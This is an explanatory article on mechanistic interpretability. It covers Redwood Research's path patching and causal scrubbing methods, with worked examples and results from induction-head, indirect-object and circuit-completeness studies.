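# Redwood Research's path patching paper and the limits of circuit localization

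## Circuits, patching and causal scrubbing

Path patching is a method for testing claims about where in a neural network a behavior comes from. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a network does by reverse-engineering its internal computations. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues gave the method its general form at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023). It grew out of two projects Redwood worked on in 2022. One mapped how a small language model picks the right name to finish a sentence, and the other, causal scrubbing, is a procedure for grading such maps.

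### A transformer as a sum of paths

A GPT-style language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. It keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each position in the text. Each vector starts as an embedding, which encodes the token at that position, and then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that processes each position separately.

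Heads and MLPs add to the vector rather than overwriting it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream and treat it as a channel, since any layer can read what earlier layers wrote there. At the end, the model converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token, then converts the logits into probabilities.

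An attention head performs two separable computations. It determines how much attention each position gets by computing a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each position so far, and giving most attention to the positions whose keys best match the query. It determines what information to move to the current position by computing a value vector at each position and summing the values in proportion to the attention. Queries, keys and values are all computed from the residual stream, so earlier layers can influence a head through any of the three.

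Addition is what makes paths possible. Take a model with a single attention layer and no MLP, and write E for the embedding, U for the final conversion to logits and H₁ to Hₙ for the heads. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the whole model is

U (1 + H₁ + … + Hₙ) E = UE + UH₁E + … + UHₙE.

Each term on the right is one path from input to output. The UE path skips every head and can only capture which token tends to follow which, as "Obama" follows "Barack". A second layer contributes a second bracket. With eight heads in each layer, there are 9 × 9 = 81 paths, of which 64 pass through a head in both layers. The algebra is exact only while the attention weights stay fixed, but those weights also depend on the stream. MLPs are nonlinear, so their response to a sum of two inputs is not the sum of their responses to each. In a full transformer, one can still list the paths and intervene on them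 one at a time, but their effects no longer add up.

### Circuits, localization and induction

A circuit is a small set of components and connections thought to produce some behavior. Researchers treat the network as a computational graph, with operations as nodes and the values passed between them as edges, and the circuit is a subgraph. A full circuit explanation also states what each part computes. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2025) describes the goal of mechanistic interpretability as finding intelligible algorithms that faithfully simplify a network's opaque details. Localization only identifies which parts matter for the behavior, so a researcher can be right that a certain attention head matters and still be wrong about what it does.

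The best-known circuit explains induction, in which a model continues a repeated sequence the way it went before. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues illustrate induction with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Given only the token "N", GPT-2 predicts common continuations such as "athan" or "ancy". Given "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", it assigns a much higher probability to "athan".

The standard account, from Elhage and colleagues, needs two heads in different layers. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head at "athan" attends one step back and adds to the residual stream at "athan" the information that the previous token was "N". In the later layer, an induction head at the final "N" forms a query for "N", which matches the key at "athan" because of that added information. The head then attends to "athan" and copies it toward the output. One layer could not do this, because the information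 has to be in the stream before the induction head reads it, and Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers. They also allowed that the real mechanism could be more complicated.

The account's localization claim is that the induction head receives its values and queries along direct paths from the token embeddings, and its keys along a path through the previous-token head. Researchers can test this without taking a view on what the heads represent.

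### Patching, and the circuit for indirect objects

The basic tool for such tests is activation patching. A researcher runs the network on one input, replaces an internal value with the value it takes on another input, and observes how the output changes. For example, a model may favor "she" after "The nurse said that" but "he" after "The man said that". If copying a single attention head's activation from the "man" run into the "nurse" run moves the answer toward "he", that head carries some of the relevant information.

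Activation patching can show that an attention head affects the output, but not whether it does so directly or only by changing what later heads do. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced the first form of path patching, in *Interpretability in the Wild*, to tell these apart. They pick a sending head and a receiver, which may be the logits or the query, key or value input of a later head. They then run the model on the original sentence, but replace the sender's contribution to the receiver with the contribution it would make on a different sentence. The replacement travels through the residual stream and MLPs but not through other attention heads, and everything after the receiver runs as normal.

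Their task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on 99.3% of 100,000 such prompts. The researchers made the second sentence in each pair by substituting three unrelated names, which removes the information needed to solve the task but keeps the grammar.

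Wang and colleagues worked backward from the output. They first used the logits as the receiver and found three late heads where patching any one sharply reduced the model's preference for the right name. These "name movers" attend to a name and copy it. The researchers then used the name movers' queries as the receiver and found four more heads, which steer attention away from the repeated name. Still earlier heads detect the repetition. Together, these heads find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

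The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Wang and colleagues say it makes up 1.1% of the model, but that figure counts each head separately at each token position; 26 is 18% of the model's 144 heads. They left the MLPs intact, although removing all of them after the first layer destroys the model's ability to do the task. They also found backup name movers, heads that take over the copying only when an experimenter disables the regular ones, so testing a circuit can change which heads do the task. They report that the circuit beat a naive alternative but failed their most demanding test. Researchers still use the task as a testbed, most recently in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

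This early path patching was an exploratory tool, with one sender at a time. It did not give a verdict on a whole explanation.

### How causal scrubbing works

Wang and colleagues had to devise their own criteria for judging their circuit, as researchers normally did. As late as 2024, the survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator* found that most studies relied on ad hoc evaluations and shared no theoretical foundation. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) offers one test that applies to almost any interpretation and produces a single number.

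Causal scrubbing tests an interpretation of a network by swapping activations that the interpretation treats as interchangeable. If some part of the network matters only because it represents a certain feature of the input, then replacing its activation with its activation on any other input that has the same feature should not affect the network's behavior. Causal scrubbing makes as many of these swaps as the interpretation permits, all in the same run, and checks whether the behavior stays the same.

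A hypothesis has three parts: the network's computational graph; a smaller graph, the interpretation, whose nodes compute features a person can understand; and a mapping from each interpretation node to a network node. If one feature feeds another in the interpretation, the corresponding network nodes must also be connected. Network nodes outside the mapping count as unimportant.

Redwood's worked example is a network that takes three numbers and has internal nodes A, B and C feeding a node D. The hypothesis is that A represents whether the first number is greater than 3, B whether the second is, and D whether at least one of them is, while C and the third number do not matter. When the network runs on (5, 6, 7), A's activation can be replaced under the hypothesis with the one from (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. The same swap is not allowed at B, because 6 is greater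 than 3 and 0 is not. C can take its activation from any input. Because A is hypothesized to depend only on the first number, the second and third numbers that feed into A can also come from any input.

The full algorithm applies this reasoning from the output backward:

1. Draw a reference input at random from the dataset and keep its correct label.
2. Look at the nodes that feed the output. For each important one, draw a new input that agrees with the reference on that node's feature. For the unimportant ones, draw one random input and use their activations on it.
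3. Treat each new input as the reference for its own node and repeat step 2 one level further back, until the process reaches the network's input.
4. Compute the output from this patchwork, measure the loss against the original label, and average over many draws.

The loss is a penalty for giving the correct answer a low probability, so lower is better. Redwood reports the result as the share of loss recovered:

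(baseline loss − scrubbed loss) / (baseline loss − original loss).

A score of 100% means that the scrubbed network did as well as the intact one, and 0% means that it did no better than a baseline for an explanation with no content. Scores can fall outside that range. The method takes a lot of computation because the algorithm visits a node once for every path from it to the output, and in the worst case the work grows exponentially with the size of the interpretation.

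Earlier studies mostly tested whether a component was unimportant by setting its output to zero or to its average. Redwood Research objects that this tests the wrong claim, because a later layer may rely on the output having roughly its usual size and spread even when it carries no useful information about the current input. Replacing the output with the component's activation on another real input keeps those general properties and breaks only the link to the original input.

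### What scrubbing found

Redwood's *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests the method on induction in a small model with two attention layers, eight heads per layer and no MLPs. The researchers identified two induction heads and one previous-token head from their attention patterns, and measured the loss only after tokens where induction tends to help. The intact model had a loss of 0.160. Feeding the induction heads an unrelated text raised it to 0.213, and the scores below are shares of this 0.053 increase.

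| Hypothesis about the induction heads | Values | Queries | Keys | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 90% | 51% | 79% | 35% |
| Adds the other first-layer heads, with attention patterns taken from unrelated text | 97% | 76% | 86% | 62% |
| Also lets queries and keys use the last three tokens | 97% | 87% | 91% | 76% |
| Also leaves four first-layer heads intact for queries and keys | 97% | 98% | 97% | 91% |
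| Instead treats three of those four, for queries, as always attending to the current token | 97% | 97% | 91% | 86% |
| Also sorts the previous-token head's behavior into typical and atypical cases | 97% | 97% | 94% | 89% |

The standard account does fairly well on values and poorly on queries, and it recovers about a third of the loss when all three of its claims are tested together. The repaired versions add that the induction heads read the current token partly through other first-layer heads, which transform it in predictable ways, and that they match on several consecutive tokens rather than one. The hypothesis with the highest score, 91%, is less specific because it leaves four heads untouched instead of explaining them. Redwood preferred the more specific version, which scores 86%.

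Redwood asked some of the researchers behind the original work on induction heads to guess the standard account's score, and their guesses were roughly right. So they already saw the two-head account as a simplification, and the experiment measured how much it left out. Most of the hypotheses specified only which paths mattered, not what the nodes represented, so testing them was close to path patching, a special case of causal scrubbing.

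Redwood also studied a small transformer that classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. The researchers believed that three heads passed the important information to the output. Two of them tested whether the string began with an open bracket and had equal numbers of each kind, and the third tested whether the nesting depth ever became negative. Adding a detailed account of how the first two got their information gave a score of 88%. Adding one for the third head instead gave 84%, and adding both gave 72%. A more specific hypothesis permits more swaps, so a single run here could combine up to 51 different inputs, and a small mistake in the hypothesis can lower the score at each swap.

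Even 72% is less impressive than it sounds, because the baseline for this task shuffles the network's very confident answers among the wrong strings, which is much worse than not knowing the answer. At 72%, the scrubbed network had a loss of 1.22, about twice the loss from ignoring the string and always predicting the overall proportion of balanced strings. Scores like these later helped turn Redwood against the whole line of research. The toy network's clear division of labor also doesn't carry over to ordinary language models. *Failure by Interference* examined models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters and found that many components make independent predictions about brackets, some reliable and some not, and that errors occur when the unreliable ones outweigh the reliable ones.

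### Interpretations that scrubbing cannot tell apart

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tested the method on artificial graphs whose workings were known in advance. In one test, the graph added four digits in a certain order, and the researchers scored 24 hypotheses, one for each possible ordering. Hypotheses equivalent to the true one had a loss of about zero, and the loss rose with the number of steps a hypothesis got wrong. The method worked as intended here, but it can also pass a false hypothesis when errors in opposite directions cancel in the average.

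Suppose that part of a network sorts a list. One researcher says it uses Quicksort, which splits the list around a chosen element and sorts the two sides, while another says it uses Mergesort, which sorts two halves and then merges them. If each hypothesis represents the sorting as a single node, causal scrubbing must give them the same score. The method uses a hypothesis only to determine which inputs share the same value at a node. Both algorithms return the same sorted list for every input, so the two hypotheses permit the same swaps. Causal scrubbing also can't distinguish between two features that always occur together in the dataset.

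A more specific hypothesis helps. If the researchers give the intermediate lists their own nodes, the two algorithms make different predictions and the test can distinguish them, at least down to the level of detail the researchers have specified. Below that level, any mechanism with the same inputs and outputs on the test data will pass. Two such mechanisms may behave differently on other inputs, which is why *Practical Pitfalls* warns that an interpretation is "only as reassuring as the most malicious implementation compatible with it".

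## How path patching tests a hypothesis

Path patching tests the claim that certain paths through a network produce a given behavior. A researcher runs the network with one input on those paths and a second input on the rest. If the claim is right, the second input should not affect the output, and the size of any difference measures how much the claim leaves out. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the procedure from a single sender to any set of paths in any computational graph, and defined a score for the result.

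### The four parts of a hypothesis

A hypothesis in this format consists of:

1. A computational graph of the network.
2. A measure of dissimilarity, δ, between two outputs. For single numbers, δ can be the absolute difference. For next-token probabilities, it can be the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another.
3. A set of important paths. All other paths count as unimportant.
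4. A distribution over pairs of inputs. Each pair has a reference input r, which goes to the important paths, and a counterfactual input c, which goes to the unimportant ones.

The graph limits what a researcher can claim. If an attention layer is a single node, a hypothesis cannot single out one of its heads until the researcher splits the layer into heads. Researchers can also split a text into positions, or an activation into the part in some subspace and the remainder. These splits change which paths exist but leave the network's output the same on every input.

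An activation can also be split into its average over the dataset and its deviation from that average. The average is unimportant by definition, because it is the same on the reference and counterfactual inputs. When both inputs come from the same dataset, path patching therefore detects only information that varies between inputs. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) gives an example from a small language model answering two-option questions about capital cities. Setting twelve selected neurons to zero cut the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%. Replacing their activations with those from other capital questions had almost no effect, because the activations were nearly the same on every question. The right answer's lead depended on these activations, but Yavuz found no evidence that they carried information about the particular question.

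The counterfactual input may be another text from the dataset, an edited version of the reference input, an average input or all zeros. Each choice is a different experiment, and in GPT-2 the choice changed which attention heads appeared to matter.

### One copy of the input for every path

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues explain the method with a network of two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to a running total:

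A = f₀(x) + x

G(x) = f₁(A) + A

Suppose a researcher thinks that f₀ affects the output directly but that f₁ doesn't use f₀'s output. This can happen in a transformer when a later layer reads from a different part of the residual stream than an earlier layer writes to. To test this hypothesis, the researcher has to change f₀'s contribution to f₁ without changing its contribution to the final sum. This is impossible in the original graph because f₁ and the final sum receive the same A.

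An operation called Treeify removes the obstacle. Wherever several nodes use the same value, it gives each of them a separate copy of that value and of everything upstream that produces it. Here it first makes two copies of A, one for f₁ and one for the final sum. Each copy of A uses x twice, once through f₀ and once directly, so there are four copies of x in the end, one for each path:

G_T(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

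If all four copies have the same value, the network is equivalent to the original. To test whether the path through f₀ into f₁ is unimportant, the researcher sets x₃ to the counterfactual input c and the other three copies to the reference input r. In general, G_H(r, c) is the output when the paths that are important under hypothesis H receive r and all other paths receive c.

### The score

The average unexplained effect (AUE) is the average dissimilarity between the network's normal output and its patched output, over pairs drawn from the chosen distribution:

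AUE(H) = E[δ(G(r), G_H(r, c))]

The average total effect (ATE) is the same average when every path receives the counterfactual:

ATE(H) = E[δ(G(r), G(c))]

Their ratio gives the proportion explained:

proportion explained = (1 − AUE / ATE) × 100%

A hypothesis that labels every path important scores 100%, and one that labels none important scores 0%. The score is negative when patching some of the paths disturbs the output more than patching all of them. Some experiments replace the ATE with the effect of a narrower baseline, such as patching only the paths through certain heads.

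A perfect hypothesis would have zero dissimilarity on every pair. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found this standard too strict for modern networks, because meeting it requires a very narrow dataset or a hypothesis that includes nearly everything. They instead average the dissimilarity across pairs. Because an average can hide a large effect on a few inputs, they suggest using the maximum where rare failures matter.

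Researchers often want to explain only why a network predicts well, not its whole output. To do this, they add the correct label and the loss to the graph, always keep the label that belongs to the reference input, and use the absolute difference in loss as δ. Paths that only move probability from one wrong token to another then count as unimportant. But a network that is usually right and very confident has an enormous loss when it receives the wrong input, so the ATE is large and even a poor hypothesis can score close to 100%. The bracket classifier's scores under causal scrubbing had the same flaw. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest dividing by the loss from a uniform guess, or from predicting how often each answer occurs, instead of the ATE.

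### Working through the small network

Let f₀(x) = 2x and f₁(a) = a², with reference input 1 and counterfactual input 2. On the reference, A is 3 and the output is 9 + 3 = 12. On the counterfactual, A is 6 and the output is 36 + 6 = 42. With only one pair, the ATE is the difference between the two outputs, 30.

| Paths that receive the counterfactual | Output | Change from 12 | Proportion explained |
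|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 0 | 100% |
| x → output | 13 | 1 | 97% |
| x → f₀ → output | 14 | 2 | 93% |
| x → f₁ → output | 19 | 7 | 77% |
| x → f₀ → f₁ → output | 28 | 16 | 47% |
| Both paths through f₀ | 30 | 18 | 40% |
| Both paths through f₁ | 39 | 27 | 10% |
| All four | 42 | 30 | 0% |

The researcher's hypothesis that f₁ does not use f₀ corresponds to the row with an output of 28. In this test f₀ sends 4 to f₁ instead of 2, so f₁ receives 4 + 1 = 5 and returns 25. Adding the unpatched A, which is 3, gives 28. The AUE is 16, so the proportion explained is 1 − 16/30, or 47%. The hypothesis is wrong because more than half of the total effect remains unexplained.

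Patching the whole node f₀ changes A to 5 everywhere and gives an output of 25 + 5 = 30. The change in output combines an effect of 16 through f₁ with a direct effect of 2, and a researcher who knows only the total can't separate the two. Any hypothesis about nodes can be restated as one about paths, but the reverse isn't true.

The table also shows why a set of paths has to be tested together. Separately, the two paths through f₁ change the output by 7 and 16, but together they change it by 27, because f₁ squares the sum of its inputs.

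In language models, testing whole components can give very different results from testing only selected connections between them. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted circuits for copying a repeated sequence from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They varied how common the tokens in the sequences were and identified the edges that appeared in the circuits for every condition. Keeping only those edges gave accuracies between 12% and 62%, while keeping every outgoing edge of the same components gave 51% to 99%. In the largest model, the difference was 85 percentage points. Much of the components' apparent success therefore came from connections outside the selected edges. Paths are more specific than edges, since many paths can run through one edge.

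### Why the unimportant paths share one counterfactual

Path patching feeds the same counterfactual input to all the unimportant paths. A researcher could instead draw a different input for each path, but Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give several reasons not to.

One reason to use the same counterfactual input for all unimportant nodes is to keep results consistent when the graph is rewritten. If a researcher splits an unimportant node into two nodes that add up to the original, the two together should still be unimportant. When both are evaluated on the same counterfactual input, their sum is the value the original node has on that input, but when they are evaluated on different inputs, the sum may be a value the original node never produces.

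Networks also often spread a computation over several components that do roughly the same thing. Suppose three components each output +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, and a later node takes their mean. The mean is always +1 or −1 if all three use the same counterfactual input, but it can be 1/3 if each uses a different one, which never happens in normal operation. Any change in the output might then come from that unusual value.

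Two paths can also cancel each other. Suppose the output is f₀(x) + x with f₀(x) = −0.9x, so an input of 1 gives 0.1 and an input of 2 gives 0.2. With 1 as the reference and 2 as the counterfactual, patching only the direct path gives −0.9 + 2 = 1.1. The output changes by 1.0, ten times the total effect, for a score of −900%. Patching both paths with the same counterfactual changes the output by only 0.1. A network might learn such a pair to erase information that would harm its predictions. Using the same counterfactual for both paths makes the test more lenient in this respect, because it can count them as unimportant even though each has a large effect by itself.

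Finally, using one counterfactual reduces computation. The number of paths through a residual network grows exponentially with its depth, but the software can compute f₀(c) once and reuse it wherever it appears.

### A special case of causal scrubbing

Like causal scrubbing, path patching makes swaps at unimportant nodes, but it does not swap between inputs that share a hypothesized feature. Geiger and colleagues describe causal scrubbing as intervening on every connection in the network, including those inside the circuit, whereas in path patching the important paths carry the reference input from beginning to end.

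Path patching doesn't test claims about what a node represents. In Redwood Research's example network with nodes A, B and C, it could test whether C matters and whether A depends only on the first of the three input numbers, but not whether A represents that the first number is greater than 3. The hypothesis that A checks for even numbers would get the same score if it specified the same paths.

Path patching takes less compute than causal scrubbing because each run needs only two inputs, while causal scrubbing generally needs more. A researcher can first use path patching to find which connections matter, then use causal scrubbing once they have a theory of what those connections carry.

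### Errors that cancel

A good score does not prove a hypothesis. A developer of causal scrubbing, commenting on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, described the test as a way to derive a prediction from a hypothesis and noted that "False hypotheses can make true predictions".

*Practical Pitfalls* constructs such a case. A network receives a list of digits followed by either +1 or −1, each equally often. The right answer is the sum of the whole list, but the network always returns 2 too much, so its loss, the absolute error, is always 2. The false hypothesis is that the last element doesn't matter. To test it, the experimenters replace the last element with one from another random input:

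| Last element | Share of cases | Loss before | Loss after | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 becomes −1 | 25% | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| −1 becomes +1 | 25% | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Stays the same | 50% | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The swap changes the output in half of all cases, but the increases and decreases in loss cancel. The average loss is 2.0 before and after the swap, compared with 6.0 for random labels, so the false hypothesis gets a perfect score on a measure based on average loss. Such cancellation is more likely when a network performs poorly, because a swap based on a wrong hypothesis can then lower the loss on some of the inputs the network gets wrong.

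The AUE avoids the problem because it takes the absolute change on each example before averaging, which gives 1.0 here. Opposite effects within a single example can still cancel.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also describe a version that compares average losses, because it is sometimes useful to let opposite effects cancel across examples. Suppose a researcher wants to find where a model stores facts about animals, and asks it which of two animals is bigger. The model's answers also depend on how common each animal's name is. If the dataset contains a "smaller" version of every "bigger" question, the effect of name frequency cancels on average, and the parts of the model responsible for it count as unimportant.

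Commenters on *Practical Pitfalls* disagreed about which measure is better. One defended average loss, arguing that some of a network's behavior is random interference that an explanation shouldn't have to reproduce. Another replied that a mechanism with no net effect on one dataset may determine how the network performs on the next, so an explanation that misses it is wrong in a way that matters. The second argument is stronger when the goal is to predict behavior on new inputs, which is a large part of why safety researchers want explanations.

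### Redundancy and completeness

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues illustrate another limit with a majority vote. Suppose five identical components vote on the output, and all five vote yes on the reference and no on the counterfactual. To test the hypothesis that only three of them are important, path patching changes the other two votes to no. The output is still yes, so the AUE is zero and the hypothesis scores 100%. The same is true for any three of the five, so ten different hypotheses score perfectly, and each omits two components identical to the three it includes.

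A set of two voters scores 0%, because the other three outvote them. Patching one voter at a time never changes the result, so by that test no voter matters. A hypothesis that includes three voters scores 100%, and so does the one that includes all five. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues prefer the smaller of two equally accurate hypotheses, which in this case is an incomplete account.

The score measures whether the chosen paths are enough to reproduce the behavior on the tested data (sufficiency), but not whether they include everything that contributes to it (completeness). In a real network, several rules of thumb that usually agree could feed into a function that levels off at high and low values. Most of these rules together would be enough to push the function's output to one end, so adding the rest would barely change the score.

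*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a simpler form of redundancy, the OR gate, where either of two components is enough to activate a third. A circuit needs only one of the two to reproduce the behavior, so a search for the smallest accurate circuit drops the other. The paper tests for completeness by removing the circuit and checking whether the rest of the network can still do the task. With an OR gate, the dropped component takes over, which shows that the circuit was incomplete.

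This removal test does not detect the missing voters. Removing the chosen three leaves two yes votes, so the behavior disappears just as it would if the circuit were complete. Wang and colleagues had proposed a stricter test, in which a researcher removes the same part from both the circuit and the full network and compares the results. After losing one voter, the three-voter circuit has two yes votes and outputs no, while the full network has four and still outputs yes. But the number of parts to try grows exponentially with the size of the circuit, and testing only a few can give an unreliable answer.

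Trained networks also have many sufficient circuits. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They ran every possible subnetwork by itself and found 85 that did the task perfectly.

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but repeated searches find different ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran the same search three times on the largest Pythia model, each time with new examples of the same kind. Only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits. Yet across the models they tested, circuits from repeated searches performed about as well on each other's test data as on their own.

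Yavuz tested whether different groups of neurons could have the same effect in three small language models. The models answered questions that required an intermediate step, such as identifying Simba before answering "Scar". Overwriting twelve neurons with their activations from a question about the intermediate step usually made the model prefer "Simba". In 17 of the 28 cases where this worked, two groups with no neurons in common could each produce the switch. The experiment patched the selected neurons rather than everything else, so it shows that different groups can be enough to change an answer, but not that different circuits can preserve one.

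### Scores hold only for the tested distribution

A score applies only to the pairs of inputs used to compute it. In a small network with f₀(x) = 2x and f₁(a) = a², the hypothesis that f₁ does not use f₀ scores 47% with reference input 1 and counterfactual input 2. Swapping the inputs lowers the score to 33%, and using reference 0 and counterfactual 1 raises it to 67%.

A path that is unimportant on one dataset can also be important on another. It may have almost no effect on the test data because the inputs that would activate it are missing, or because another path happens to cancel its effect. Neither condition has to hold on a wider range of inputs. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compare this to training, where a low loss on the training data doesn't guarantee a low loss elsewhere. They therefore treat the dataset as part of the definition of the behavior, so testing a hypothesis on one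 kind of text gives evidence about that kind of text only.

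## How circuit hypotheses fared when tested

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues first tested the standard account of induction, which left most of the induction heads' effect unexplained. A hypothesis with more paths explained much of the effect. They then studied GPT-2, where the choice of counterfactual changed which heads seemed to matter.

### Induction in a two-layer model

This model had two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLPs, like the model in Redwood's causal scrubbing experiments. The researchers number layers and heads from zero, so head 1.5 is the sixth head in the second layer. They used attention patterns to identify head 0.0 as a previous-token head and heads 1.5 and 1.6 as induction heads.

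The researchers ran their tests on the first 300 tokens of each of 100,000 passages from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and measured the absolute change in the loss at each token. Feeding an unrelated passage to every path through the two induction heads, while leaving all other paths alone, changed the loss by an average of 0.702 per token. The percentages below are shares of that effect, so 100% would fully account for what the two heads contribute, but not for the whole model.

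One of their examples is the song lyric "I missed you so bad I missed you so". The model predicts "much" after the first "so" but "bad" after the second. Under the standard account, an induction head at the second "so" gets its query directly from that token and its value directly from "bad". Its key at "bad" comes through head 0.0, which supplies the preceding "so".

| Paths in the hypothesis | Values | Queries | Keys | All together |
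|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 64.1% | 48.7% | 53.5% | 28.2% |
| Adds same-position paths through the first layer | 86.2% | 72.6% | 55.8% | 48.6% |
| Also lets queries and keys use a three-token window | – | – | – | 55.2% |
| Also lets head 1.5's keys use the token it would copy | – | – | – | 73.5% |

The combined score is lower than the others because testing the values alone leaves the queries and keys intact, while in the combined test errors in all three add up.

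The researchers first refined the hypothesis after seeing that several first-layer heads put much of their attention on their own position. When a head does this, its output is a linear transformation of the normalized token there, so an induction head can get the same information from that output as from the token's embedding. They added these paths for all eight first-layer heads, which raised the scores for queries and values by more than 20 points. The score for keys rose only 2 points, but for keys they had also removed the paths from tokens further back than the previous one. They took the small gain as a sign that those tokens mattered.

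This led to the second refinement. Head 0.0 attends almost entirely to the previous token, but other heads, particularly 0.6, attend to several recent tokens. An induction head that reads from those heads can match "missed you so" rather than "so" alone. The shortest window that worked well was three tokens, and it raised the combined score from 48.6% to 55.2%. Redwood's causal scrubbing experiments had pointed to the same two omissions.

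By this point, the hypothesis included every path the researchers expected induction to need, but 45% of the effect was still unexplained. To find out why, they held one passage fixed, patched in many counterfactuals, and marked the tokens where the loss rose or fell. In an article about the musician Jon Batiste, patching head 1.5 tended to raise the loss on names that had already appeared, such as "Newport". It lowered the loss on "Jazz" in a sentence about the Newport Folk Festival and the Newport Jazz Festival, because the intact model had wrongly predicted a second "Folk" by induction and the patched model was worse at induction.

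The researchers proposed that head 1.5 also engages in "parroting", which means predicting that a token will appear again just because it appeared earlier, regardless of the token before it. They checked this by comparing two groups of tokens, those where induction helps and repeats of less common tokens. The three-token hypothesis left 24% of the effect unexplained on the induction tokens (0.219 of 0.907) but 54% on the repeats (0.777 of 1.444). These figures use a different baseline from the table above (0.432 on the full dataset, not 0.702), so they can't be combined with its percentages.

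For parroting, head 1.5's attention to a token has to depend on the token itself, but in the standard account, the head's keys can depend only on what came before that token. Adding paths from each token to the head's key at the same position raised the score to 73.5%.

The remaining 26.5% corresponds to an average change in loss of about 0.19 per token when the paths outside the final hypothesis receive a different passage as input. It includes changes that improve the prediction and changes that harm it. Part of it would come from matches longer than three tokens, and the researchers suggest that the heads may also have functions they did not identify.

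Adding paths usually raises the score, so the rise from 28.2% doesn't by itself show that the reason for each addition was right. Attention patterns provide some independent support for parroting, since head 1.5 repeatedly attends to names such as "Brazil" and "UFC" regardless of context.

### How the counterfactual changes the answer in GPT-2

The second study used the prompt "The organization estimates that [N]-", with N from 0 to 100. GPT-2 usually continues with a somewhat larger number, often a round one. The researchers wanted to know which attention heads use N to shape this prediction.

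They patched one head at a time, using the same sentence with a different number as the counterfactual, and measured the KL divergence from the normal output. They compared this with two common alternatives: adding random noise to the input and setting a head's output to zero. Swapping the number identified fewer heads than adding noise. Two of the heads that made the difference in GPT-2 small were 5.6 and 6.1:

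| What the patched heads receive | Head 5.6 | Head 6.1 | All heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy version of the prompt | 82.5% | 83.9% | 26.9% |
| Prompt with another number | 88.0% | 88.3% | 88.1% |

The entries show the probability that the completion is a number, which is 88.1% without any intervention. The researchers speculate that the two heads help the model recognize that the token before the hyphen is a number. Noise can destroy that information, but swapping one number for another preserves it. Swapping the number in all heads at once changed the output distribution even more than noise did, but it changed which number the model predicted rather than how likely the model was to predict a number.

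Leaving out heads 5.6 and 6.1 is reasonable if the question is which heads use the value of N, but not if it is how GPT-2 completes the range. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) raises the same concern about patching between paired prompts. In its early experiments, this kind of patching gave good scores more easily than replacing activations with their averages, but the resulting circuits were unsatisfying.

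Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues argue that swapping numbers keeps the network closer to its normal operation than noise or zeros do. But they say that without a ground truth, nobody can be certain which set of heads better represents the real mechanism. A method that finds fewer heads may be more precise, or it may have missed some.

### Choosing heads automatically

Choosing the induction paths took a lot of manual work. For the number task, the researchers also tried a simple greedy search, which adds heads to the hypothesis in order of how much patching each one changes the output. In GPT-2 small, two of the 144 heads, 9.1 and 8.8, recovered 72.8% of the loss, and eight recovered 98.0%.

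Two heads therefore scored about as well as the final induction hypothesis, but on a much easier task. The prompts were all the same sentence with one number changed, while the induction study used 100,000 different passages. The greedy hypothesis also counted every path through a chosen head as important, without specifying where the head gets its inputs. The induction study started with two known heads and tested explanations of where their inputs came from.

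Scoring heads one at a time can also rank them in the wrong order. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) tested the name movers and their backups in GPT-2's circuit for indirect objects. With the usual patching, the backups scored 0.74 and the name movers only 0.14, because the backups take over when the name movers are disabled. When the researchers prevented later components from compensating, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. They also developed a search that scores sets of heads, which did at least as well as exact scoring of single heads at finding circuits whose removal harms performance on one task more than on others.

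### Whether a task has a single circuit

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) tested six published circuits against three ideals. A circuit should outperform the full model as often as the full model outperforms it. When the circuit is removed, the remaining network's performance should be statistically independent of the full model's. The circuit should also contain no unnecessary edges. The two circuits hard-coded into synthetic models fit these ideals, but none of the four found in trained transformers passed all three tests, though the induction circuit passed two.

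Later work questioned whether a task has only one circuit. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for a circuit that identifies the indirect object, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both ranked the right name above the wrong one every time. They shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges in either, which is close to the overlap expected by chance. Only 11 edges appeared in every circuit across twenty searches.

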